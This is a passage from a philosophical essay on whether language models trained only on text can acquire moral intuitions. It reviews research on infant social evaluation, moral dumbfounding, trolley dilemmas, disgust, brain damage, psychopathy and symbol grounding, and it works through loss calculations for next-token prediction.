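If the true rate of choosing the helper were 75%, exactly 16 babies would choose it about one time in 700, and 16 or fewer about one time in 500. If babies had no preference, exactly 16 would choose the helper 14% of the time, so the result is about a hundred times more probable with no preference than at 75%. A weak preference is harder to exclude, because at a true rate of 60%, 16 or fewer would choose the helper about one time in six.

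By the same calculation, if the true rate were 75%, 15 or fewer of 24 babies would choose the helper about one time in eight, so the first box experiment is hardly a failure. The second is stronger evidence against that rate, because 12 or fewer would choose the helper only about one time in 140.

In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) ran the same version of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, with a larger sample than earlier studies. They analysed the choices of 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object instead, about 56% chose the block that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or does not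 exist.

Other evidence is more favourable. According to Schlingloff and colleagues, a 2018 review by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian of 26 published and unpublished studies found that infants preferred helpful characters overall. But Margoni and Surian warned that researchers may have left negative results unpublished, and they found larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in work by independent laboratories. Their review also predates the 37-laboratory study.

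*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), the most recent study with a positive result, measured where 24 babies looked during video calls at home. A toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" On average the babies looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

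Chance would almost never produce a split like that, and the researchers had registered their main analysis in advance. The meaning of the looking times is less clear. In the 2007 experiment, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer than when it approached the helper, which the researchers interpreted as surprise. In 2026, Woo and colleagues interpreted longer looking as a preference. Both interpretations are reasonable, because watching an event is different from choosing between two characters, but looking time alone cannot show whether a baby approves of the helper or finds it more interesting. The two events in the ball game also look different, since only the helper's event ends with a rolling ball and a catch.

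The looking result gives some reason to think that babies near their first birthday can tell helpers from hinderers and respond to them differently. The claim about six-month-olds rests mainly on the hill result, which did not replicate in its largest test.

### Liking, social evaluation and moral judgement

Even a reliable preference for helpers could reflect simple attraction, social evaluation or moral judgement. A baby may be drawn to a block because it is red or because something near it bounces. In social evaluation, the baby favours or avoids an individual because of how that individual treated someone else. Moral judgement also requires the baby to see the act as right or wrong, not just the individual as good or bad company.

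The block without eyes and the uphill gaze both help to separate liking from social evaluation. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) provides further evidence. Children aged 8 and 15 months saw someone try and fail to open a box containing a toy while two potential helpers watched. The toys then changed places, and the helpers opened different boxes. To tell which one had helped, a child had to know whether the person wanted to open the original box or get the toy that had been in it. The children responded differently to the two helpers, in line with their growing understanding of means and ends.

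Other experiments have found more sophisticated preferences. Salvadori and colleagues mention findings that eight-month-olds prefer a character who tries and fails to help over one who tries and fails to hinder, and that ten-month-olds prefer helpers only if both characters knew what the protagonist wanted. Babies have also preferred a character who hindered a previous hinderer over one who helped that hinderer. Scarf and colleagues thought that simple associations could explain this preference too. If all these results are sound, a critic needs a different association for almost every experiment. But many of the experiments used the same reaching test as the hill study, whose result did not replicate in a large sample, so we should be cautious about them too.

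Moral judgement is harder to establish than social evaluation. Hamlin and colleagues, quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, argued that the babies' evaluations have "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", because the babies were third parties who had neither gained nor lost anything on the hill. But a creature looking for useful partners would also watch how others treat third parties. Someone who helps a stranger may later help me, and I can act on that without thinking that hindering is wrong. Hamlin and colleagues present the ability as a way to tell friend from foe, and they grant that many aspects of a full moral system are beyond babies who cannot speak.

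The ten-month-olds' surprise in 2007 suggests that they expected the climber to avoid the hinderer, but it need not reflect the expectation of shared blame that, for Kauppinen, makes anger moral. The hinderer had just pushed the climber, so the climber had its own reason to stay away. A moral expectation would also cover onlookers with nothing at stake. The six-month-olds showed no sign of surprise even about the climber.

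In these experiments, babies also choose between characters, whereas the intuitions philosophers use are mostly about acts. An adult can like a colleague and still think she was wrong to lie yesterday. In an experiment Woo and colleagues designed to study impressions of character, 48 babies watched one rabbit behave the same way five times and another behave the opposite way four times and then switch. The babies did not look reliably longer when the rabbit switched. Afterwards, 27 of the 48 looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more often. One planned analysis found that the babies looked more at that rabbit, but other analyses did not. In another experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the babies showed no preference. They may have formed a rough impression of each rabbit without registering an individual bad act as bad.

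Animals never acquire language, so they can help show whether social evaluation needs it. Schlingloff and colleagues note that researchers have adapted the choice test for bonobos, capuchin monkeys and dogs. In a 2018 study, Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare found that bonobos tended to prefer the hinderer, perhaps because they are attracted to dominant individuals. If so, an animal without language can evaluate others by how they treat third parties and still favour the one most people would condemn.

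Deaf children who learn language late because their hearing families do not sign would be a more direct test, since they are old enough to protest, share and take sides. However, the best-known studies of these children test whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs. A child who struggles with that may think an accident was deliberate, but this would not show whether the child needs language to object to deliberate harm.

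### What premise 2 needs from infancy

Even if babies do evaluate helpers and hinderers before they can speak, it would not follow that adult moral intuitions depend on this ability. Most babies crawl before they walk, but those who never crawl learn to walk too. To show that adult intuitions depend on the early ability, researchers would have to follow children over time, find that those with weaker early reactions later had different or fewer moral intuitions, and rule out other causes, such as upbringing. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the early reaction is a gut feeling, because reaching for a block does not show that the baby feels anything about it.

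The sceptic can defend a weaker version of the premise without relying on the puppet experiments. Babies cry when they are hurt and calm down when someone holds them, long before they know a word for either. These reactions are nonverbal and evaluative, though not moral. When a child later learns the word "hurt", these reactions may also provide the grounding that a text-only model lacks.

If six-month-olds already disapproved of hindering, as the hill experiment seemed to show, much of the basis of morality would be in place before language, and text might only describe it. But if they start with little more than comfort and distress, as this version suggests, they must later learn which acts count as hindering, when hindering is justified, and why an onlooker should care. Children learn a good deal of that by watching people and from how people treat them, but they also learn it through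 talk, and people write much of that talk down.

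## What gut feelings do in adult moral judgement

Premise 2 is easier to test in adults than in babies, because adults can say what they feel, and researchers can provoke a feeling in them or study people who have lost the capacity for it. If wordless evaluative reactions produce moral verdicts, strengthening a reaction should change verdicts, and people who lack the reaction should judge differently from others. If people need such reactions only while they are learning to judge, losing them in adulthood should impair moral judgement much less than never having had them.

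### The social intuitionist model

Haidt's model has six links between intuition, judgement and reasoning, several of which run from one person to another. Suppose Anna's friend tells her that Robert mistreated her. In the first link, intuitive judgement, a verdict against Robert comes to Anna's mind with a feeling of dislike, and she is not aware of any steps that led to it. In the second, post hoc reasoning, she looks for arguments to support her verdict. In the third, reasoned persuasion, she puts those arguments to someone else. Haidt thinks that when this works, it is usually because her words trigger a new intuition in the listener, not because the logic is compelling. In the fourth, social persuasion, people drift towards the verdicts of those they like, even without hearing any arguments.

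The last two links are private, and Haidt thinks they are rarer. In reasoned judgement, Anna argues herself out of her first reaction. This is most likely if the reaction was weak. If it was strong, she may still have it even while she says the opposite. In private reflection, she imagines the affair from Robert's side, feels a pang of sympathy, and has two intuitions to choose between.

Reasoning matters in Haidt's model, but mostly in conversation. Haidt counts intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, so he does not oppose emotion to thought. But his definition of a moral intuition includes a valence, such as good or bad, like or dislike. An impression that an act was wrong would not qualify if it had no valence.

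Haidt also contrasts intuition and reasoning in a table. He lists the intuitive system as common to all mammals and dependent on the brain and body that house it, whereas reasoning could run on any organism or machine that follows rules. This is close to the sceptical argument. But the same table describes intuition as pattern matching and "parallel distributed processing", a term that researchers in the 1980s used for artificial neural networks. Haidt gives no reason in the table why pattern matching should need a mammal's brain and body.

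Much of Haidt's evidence came from outside morality, such as experiments in which people evaluated words and faces within a quarter of a second. For moral judgement itself, he relied heavily on dumbfounding, which is people's inability to give a rational basis for strong convictions. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, call this inability a central motivation for the intuitionist challenge to Kohlberg.

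### People who cannot say why

Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy ran the original dumbfounding interviews with students at the University of Virginia and wrote them up in 2000, but never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh (2018) reports a final sample of 30 in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*; other accounts give 31.

The lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the study's design from the manuscript. Each student faced five tasks. Two were stories, one about the siblings Julie and Mark and the other about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse at the laboratory where she works. Two had nothing to do with morality: drinking juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and selling one's soul for two dollars by signing a paper marked as not legally binding. The fifth was Kohlberg's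 dilemma about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, which was the control because the researchers expected it to encourage reasoning. The interviewer asked for a verdict and reasons, argued against whatever the student said, and then gave the student a questionnaire about confusion, confidence and reliance on gut feeling.

At first 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Students said things like "It's just wrong", and admitted that they could not explain themselves, more often about the siblings than about Heinz. The comparison with Heinz matters because a persistent interviewer can exhaust almost anyone's reasons on almost any subject. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded".

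In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons all along. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story's claims were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that sex would not harm their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences.

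They then interviewed 28 students in the style of the original study. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings, and none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs, most were dumbfounded. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their worries about harm, or had assumed they were supposed to.

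In a third study, 53 students answered questions in separate sessions over several weeks. Royzman and colleagues excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Of the 14 students left, four disapproved of the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her general principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of the original 53 who still condemned the act without a reason.

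McHugh and his colleagues have defended the existence of moral dumbfounding, though not the original numbers. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues found that in 17% of interview responses, people admitted having no reason for their judgement. In the later *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they objected that agreeing with a principle does not show that the principle produced the verdict. Someone who has already decided not to go swimming may agree that the beach will be crowded, although that was not why he decided. They also noted that telling people their answers are inconsistent puts social pressure on them, so Royzman's interviews may have talked three people out of being dumbfounded.

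The researchers tested the first objection on 110 people. When they applied Royzman's exclusions, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. But of the 22 people in the full sample who said the siblings did nothing wrong, 12 had endorsed one of the principles that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn the act. The researchers then excluded only people who had both endorsed a principle and mentioned it in their own words beforehand. This left 52 people, eight of whom said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason.

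This seems to me a fair answer to the claim that dumbfounding hardly exists, but eight people are only about 7% of the sample, and 68 of the 110 offered reasons. Dumbfounding also depends on the story and the audience. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a 2023 study found that it was most common for the footbridge case in samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, and for the cannibalism story in a Chinese sample.

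Even a genuine case of dumbfounding shows only that people can keep a verdict after their stated reasons fail, not that a feeling produced it. Fluent English speakers hear at once that "a red big car" is wrong, but few can say why. They learned the rule from other people's speech and need no emotion to apply it. So we can't use dumbfounding to determine whether an intuition came from emotion or from years of listening to people talk. As Royzman and colleagues acknowledge, the disbelief they found is also ambiguous, since people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong.

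### Two processes in the trolley cases

Greene gives feelings a narrower role than Haidt does. He compares fast emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, and deliberation to its manual mode, which is slower but can take in the details of a new situation.

In the switch case, pulling a lever to divert the trolley provokes little emotion, so people use controlled reasoning to compare one death with five, and most approve. In the footbridge case, the thought of pushing the man provokes a strong negative emotion, and most people disapprove. Those who would push him have to override that emotion, which takes effort.

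Greene and colleagues first tested this in 2001 by scanning two groups of nine people as they judged dilemmas. Up-close dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones like the switch case produced more in areas associated with working memory. In a later experiment, a distracting task slowed people down when they chose to sacrifice one person to save several, but not when they refused.

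The scans are weak evidence by themselves. The same brain area can take part in many processes, so activity in an "emotional" area does not prove that the person had an emotion. The original reaction times are even weaker evidence. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them in 2009 and found that the apparent pattern came from a few dilemmas whose proposed acts almost everybody rejected quickly. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under time pressure and then for a considered one. Most people who favoured the greater number in their considered answer had also favoured it in their immediate one, so that verdict can be intuitive too.

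Guy Kahane and colleagues have questioned what the footbridge case measures. In 2015 they reported that people who would push the man were no more concerned about distant strangers, or willing to make sacrifices themselves, than other people were, although a committed utilitarian should be. Some of them may just be less bothered by pushing him.

Even if Greene's theory is right, it only partly supports premise 2, because it ties just one kind of verdict to a strong emotional reaction. Greene allows that counting lives may need a milder feeling that gives outcomes their weight, but nobody has shown that this weight has to be a feeling rather than a preference for fewer deaths.

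### Disgust as an experimental tool

Psychologists have tested whether feelings cause moral judgements by giving people a feeling unrelated to the case they were judging. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised students to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The students judged wrongdoing more harshly when a story describing it contained their word. Some even found fault with a student representative who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest people.

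In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues described four experiments that induced disgust with a foul smell, a filthy desk, an unpleasant memory or a film clip. They reported harsher moral judgements in all four, but in three the effect depended on how closely people attended to their own bodily sensations. In a 2011 study of 57 students, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found that participants judged more harshly after a bitter drink than after a sweet one or water.

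The effect shrank as evidence accumulated. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). The average difference was very small, at 0.11 standard deviations, and fell to about zero once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that eleven research teams had repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people and had not found the original effect.

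Disgust unrelated to the act being judged therefore has little or no reliable influence on how severely people judge. Disgust at the act itself might still matter, because people may discount a feeling they can trace to a bad smell. But the evidence that it matters is correlational and inconsistent. In the 1993 study that included the dog story, people's discomfort predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, disgust at the siblings predicted disapproval on its own, but no longer did so reliably once the researchers controlled for whether people believed the relationship would survive.

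### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the brain behind the middle of the forehead, helps connect thoughts about a situation with emotional responses to it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that it does this through somatic markers. In his account, when an action turns out badly, the brain links the thought of that action to the bodily state that followed. When the person next considers the action, a trace of that state returns and steers them away before they have worked out the consequences.

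Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the proposal in 1997 with a card game. Two decks offered large prizes but even larger losses, while the other two offered smaller prizes and a net gain. Ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose one, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Six patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in this way, and three of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. Later researchers questioned healthy players more closely and found that they knew more about the decks, and sooner, than Bechara's team had thought, so the bodily signal may not come before knowledge. It is harder to explain away the patients who kept choosing decks they knew were bad.

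One of Damasio's patients, whom he calls Elliot, showed the same gap in his daily life. When he was in his thirties, surgeons removed a tumour from this region, and he then lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He said that subjects which used to move him no longer did. Yet he scored well on Kohlberg's moral dilemmas and could list sensible solutions to social problems, though he remarked afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. He had lost the ability to act on what he still knew about right and wrong.

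In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared the moral judgements of six patients who had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults with those of 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none. The patients gave ordinary answers to impersonal dilemmas and rejected selfish, up-close harm, such as getting rid of an unwanted baby. But they were more willing than the other participants to approve of a repugnant act that would save more lives, as in the footbridge case or a case in which a parent must smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding.

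In this study, damage in adulthood altered some verdicts and left most unchanged. The study did not test motivation. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues found that nine such patients were unusually lenient towards people who tried to harm someone and failed. But Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that such patients also rejected unfair offers in a bargaining game more often than other people did, even though rejecting an offer cost them money. This looks more like excess anger than a lack of feeling.

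Damage early in life seems to be much worse. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before the age of 16 months. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, but they lied, stole and attacked people, and showed no remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later compared patients with early and adult damage. Those with early damage were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, whereas those with adult damage rejected such acts, as other people do.

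Early damage thus impaired both verdicts and motivation, as one would expect if people need affect to acquire moral judgement but can keep most of it afterwards without normal affect. This is also the best clinical evidence for the sceptic, because Anderson's two patients presumably heard as much moral talk as their siblings did, yet their moral judgement was impaired. But there are very few such patients, and the injury may have disrupted learning from consequences in general rather than feeling in particular.

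### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and little guilt or concern for others, often from childhood, and many repeatedly harm people. James Blair thought they lack the normal response to other people's distress. He proposed that in most children, seeing someone cry interrupts aggression, and the child comes to associate hurting people with an unpleasant feeling. This would explain why most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

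In a study published in 1995, Blair gave this moral and conventional rules task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The psychopathic patients did not draw the usual distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did. Surprisingly, they treated conventional rules as if no authority could suspend them. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed. If so, we cannot tell from their answers whether they could distinguish the two kinds of rule.

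Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a test on which appearing strict was no advantage. They told the prisoners that other people considered half of the listed acts morally wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which half. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although some components of the score did. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) gave trolley-style dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and found broadly the same pattern of verdicts in each group. Their interpretation is the article's title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues did find a small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

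People with psychopathy therefore make close to normal moral judgements, while their moral motivation is plainly impaired. This counts against the idea that people need normal affect to learn the usual judgements. It does not show that people could learn them with no affect at all, since psychopathic people still feel pain, anger and pleasure. Aharoni's task also measured whether prisoners knew what others condemn, not whether they condemned it themselves.

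### Gut feelings as learned predictions

Peter Railton (2014), in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, argues that intuitions like Haidt's flash of revulsion and Greene's alarm are often closer to a skill than to a reflex that fires whether or not it suits the situation. On his account, the affective system tracks risks, benefits and other people's intentions, and adjusts its expectations when they prove wrong. An experienced driver eases off before she has noticed what worried her about the car ahead, and a moral intuition can likewise draw on years of experience that the person cannot put into words. Railton calls this attunement.

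Railton compares Julie and Mark to people who play Russian roulette, survive, and feel closer afterwards. Nobody was hurt, but it would be odd to say our disapproval had no basis. Unease about the siblings may likewise reflect a reasonable sense that they gambled with something important, even in people who can't explain it. This fits the disbelief Royzman's students expressed. But a learned response can still be a bad one. Someone who grows up among bigots may become finely attuned to their contempt, so his account requires that the experience behind an intuition was informative about what matters.

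Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each gave the idea a more precise form in 2013, using the theory of reinforcement learning. One way to choose an act is to work out its likely results. A cheaper way is to store a value for the act itself and update it after each outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the stored value predicted. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for shoving people, each shove ends in tears and a scolding, together scored as −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after the first shove, −3.6 after the second and −4.88 after the third. Later, the thought of shoving feels bad immediately, without any calculation.

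This may explain why people object to the footbridge push more than to the lever. Shoving people has often led to bad results, whereas pulling levers rarely has. The stored value is attached to the act itself, so it counts against pushing even when pushing would save lives. It may also explain an experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2012), in which people's blood vessels constricted when they performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, even though they knew it was harmless.

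This view partly explains the clinical findings. Elliot had already learned which acts were wrong and could still say so, even if the stored values no longer guided his choices. A child with early brain damage might never learn those values properly. The card game also shows that people can learn a bodily signal of danger, since no one has an inborn fear of card decks. Inheritance may still contribute, because the updating rule needs outcomes that are already good or bad for the learner. Evolution presumably made pain unpleasant, and perhaps other people's distress too.

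If a gut feeling were a fixed reflex that genes build into an animal's body, a network that starts from random weights could at most imitate its effects. If it is a trained prediction, a machine might form something that does the same job, given suitable feedback. A language model does learn from prediction errors, but those errors are about which token comes next. A child who shoves someone learns from the crying that follows, whereas the model learns that sentences about shoving often lead to sentences about crying, and it can learn this only if people have written such sentences.

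## What written text carries of things people leave unsaid

People seldom write down reactions they take for granted. A novelist who has a guest spit on the carpet doesn't need to add that the host minded. But the host's reaction affects what he says and does next, and pretraining makes a network predict what comes next, so a model can learn reactions that writers don't name. This weakens the case for premise 3, which denies that text carries the wordless reactions behind moral intuitions.

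### What the training objective rewards

The training program measures how badly the network predicts the text, using a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | text so far)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, the sum runs over all N tokens, and the logarithm is natural. A token contributes 0 if the network gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

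A network's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token follows a given stretch of text. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), its predictions should converge on those true probabilities with enough data, a flexible enough network and effective training. Real training falls short of this ideal but moves the predictions closer to it. A network can therefore lower its loss by keeping track of anything that affects what people write, including things they never mention.

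In a hypothetical set of two hundred short stories, a man called Tom opens his neighbour's letters while she is away in half of them and collects them for her in the other half. Maria, who lives across the street, sees him do it. The next day he sits down beside Maria on a bench, and the next word is either "left" or "stayed", depending on what she did. No story calls either act wrong, creepy or kind.

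| What Tom did | Maria left | Maria stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the letters | 80 | 20 |
| Collected the letters | 20 | 80 |

Maria left in 100 of the 200 stories. A model that ignores what Tom did can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, so its average loss on that word is −log 0.5 = 0.693. A model that takes the act into account gives the likelier word a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is

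−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.500.

Taking the act into account saves 0.193 each time, so training favours it.

A list of which words follow which act would be enough for this, but it would be no help with an act that the model had never met before. Suppose that half of all acts repel people and half do not. People respond to a repellent act by avoiding the person 80% of the time, and to any other act 20% of the time. In a new story, Tom steps over his neighbour's hearthstone, and Maria leaves when he sits down. The probability that stepping over a hearthstone repels people is now

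(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Tom then asks Maria to lunch. The model predicts that she will refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, although none of its training text was about hearthstones. Predictions like this one have an average loss of 0.627, compared with 0.693 for a model that still gives both answers a probability of 0.5.

A model could also predict people's reactions by memorising which ones tend to occur together. But 20 reactions, each of which may or may not occur, can combine in more than a million ways, and a single number for how much an act repels people can replace all those combinations. That number need not be a feeling, since it would be just as useful for predicting stories about robots programmed to avoid anyone who opens other people's letters.

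### Hidden causes in trained networks

Trained networks sometimes pick up hidden causes of this kind. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can predict text better by inferring what the text's author believes and wants. He tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. The first two types each believed a different set of statements, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written them. Partway through a new article, he could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

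Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues that comes closer to affect. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. The result shows that a network can learn valence from text without human labels. But reviewers usually say outright whether they like a product, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can recover reactions people leave out.

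An unstated reaction may also show only much later in a story. Maria might answer Tom politely and then, ten pages later, cross the street to avoid him. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network to predict the next token makes it keep such information. They generated sequences from simple processes with a few hidden states, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state at each point. In one process, different beliefs often gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This makes sense because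 every later token eventually becomes the next one, and a network that had discarded the information would predict that token less accurately.

These networks were tiny, and their vocabularies had only two or three tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token training does not guarantee that everything relevant to the future reaches the network's output stage. Shai and colleagues likewise found that in this process the information lay across several layers and not in the last one. A full-sized language model cannot store a separate value for every possible state of the world, so it would have to compress what it keeps, and Shai and colleagues leave open what it would lose.

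### What no text can reveal

Some differences are beyond any learner from text. Let s₁ and s₂ be two inner states, such as two ways of feeling indignant. By Bayes' theorem, reading a text changes the odds between them as follows:

P(s₁ | text) / P(s₂ | text) = [P(s₁) / P(s₂)] × [P(text | s₁) / P(text | s₂)]

If people in both states are equally likely to write any given text, the last fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. More text or a better network will not help tell the states apart.

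A perfect predictor would not need the difference either, because it needs only a belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as a summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the full text would. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same stream of tokens, and they expect a network to learn a minimal one.

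Few differences meet this condition exactly, since "every possible text" includes diaries, medical notes and psychology papers. Many more leave only faint traces. Suppose people in one state choose "furious" over "angry" 50% of the time, and people in another state 51% of the time. It takes roughly 10,000 examples for that gap to reach two standard errors.

The way a moral feeling feels is the part of it most likely to meet the condition. Imagine two people who condemn the same acts, blame wrongdoers equally harshly and describe their anger in the same words, but whose anger feels different. If such a pair is possible, no text could reveal the difference, though their friends couldn't detect it either. Some philosophers think such a pair is impossible because, in their view, a feeling is indignation only because of what it does. A human reader can't learn this difference from text either,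 but she can use her own anger to imagine other people's. According to premise 4, a text-only model starts with no such feeling to draw on.

Bodily changes are a less clear case. In Cushman's experiment with pretend violence, people's blood vessels constricted. People can't report such a change if they don't notice it, but researchers measured it and wrote about it, so a model can learn that it happens. The model can't learn how much a particular writer's blood vessels constricted at a given moment, unless that affected what she wrote.

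Most effects of gut feelings leave clearer traces in text. Guilty people tend to apologise, while ashamed people tend to hide. Disgust at a meal makes diners stop eating, whereas indignation at the cook makes them complain. Writers describe such behaviour constantly, often without naming the emotion.

Text also leaves out much of the setting in which people speak. "Well done" is praise when said to a child who has finished a puzzle, but sarcasm when said to a waiter who has dropped a tray. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) derives bounds on how accurately anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from words without their context. It also suggests that text-only models do well when the wording reveals a lot about the meaning. This limit matters more for transcripts of conversation than for stories, because storytellers usually describe the setting.

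### The grounding debate

Even a model that inferred every hidden cause might only be relating words to other words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. They would go from one string of unfamiliar characters to another without reaching a meaning. Harnad proposed that some basic symbols must get their meaning through the senses, and that other symbols can then build on them.

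In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has only some sticks, and asks what to do, it has no useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of language and what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

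The octopus's failure with the bear is weak evidence about language models, because it had seen only the islanders' messages, whereas a model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that models such as GPT-4 make reasonable inferences about described situations across many of the areas in which people reason. He thinks text makes this possible because it records the facts people care about and leaves out most other detail. Text is therefore compact. All of *War and Peace* takes up about three megabytes, only slightly more than the 2.5 or so needed for half a minute of very low-quality video. People care a lot about who betrayed whom, so text may be an unusually rich source of information on moral matters, though by the same reasoning it probably leaves out much of what the betrayal felt like in the body.

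Bender and Koller could reply that good advice about bears would still not show understanding. The dispute is then about what meaning is. Andreas accepts that models have no direct evidence of writers' inner states, but points out that people's intentions affect what they write, so a model can infer them. A model could still infer an intention without sharing it. Conceptual role semantics offers a more radical reply, that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its part in thinking. If that is right, words need no further connection to the senses.

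Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether models that learn to predict text also learn human-like relations between concepts. They used only base models, so human ratings in post-training cannot explain their results. One of these models, LLaMA3-70B, named the right concept from a description in 89% of cases after seeing 24 examples. The similarity between its internal representations of two concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts were. When people had to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and a maximum of 68% given how much people disagreed with each other. The largest gaps between the model and people involved colour, followed by texture and shape.

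*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that see "assertions", passages that give indirect clues about what expressions mean. It proves that with enough of these clues, a learner can work out relations like sameness of meaning in a language where, roughly, each expression has the same value everywhere. If an expression's value can change with context, there may be no program that can do this. Moral language is full of such expressions. "Wrong", for example, means one thing when applied to a lie and another when applied to a phone number. However, the proof concerns exact relations across whole classes of languages, and a model could get many moral concepts approximately right without meeting that standard.

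### What people blind from birth know

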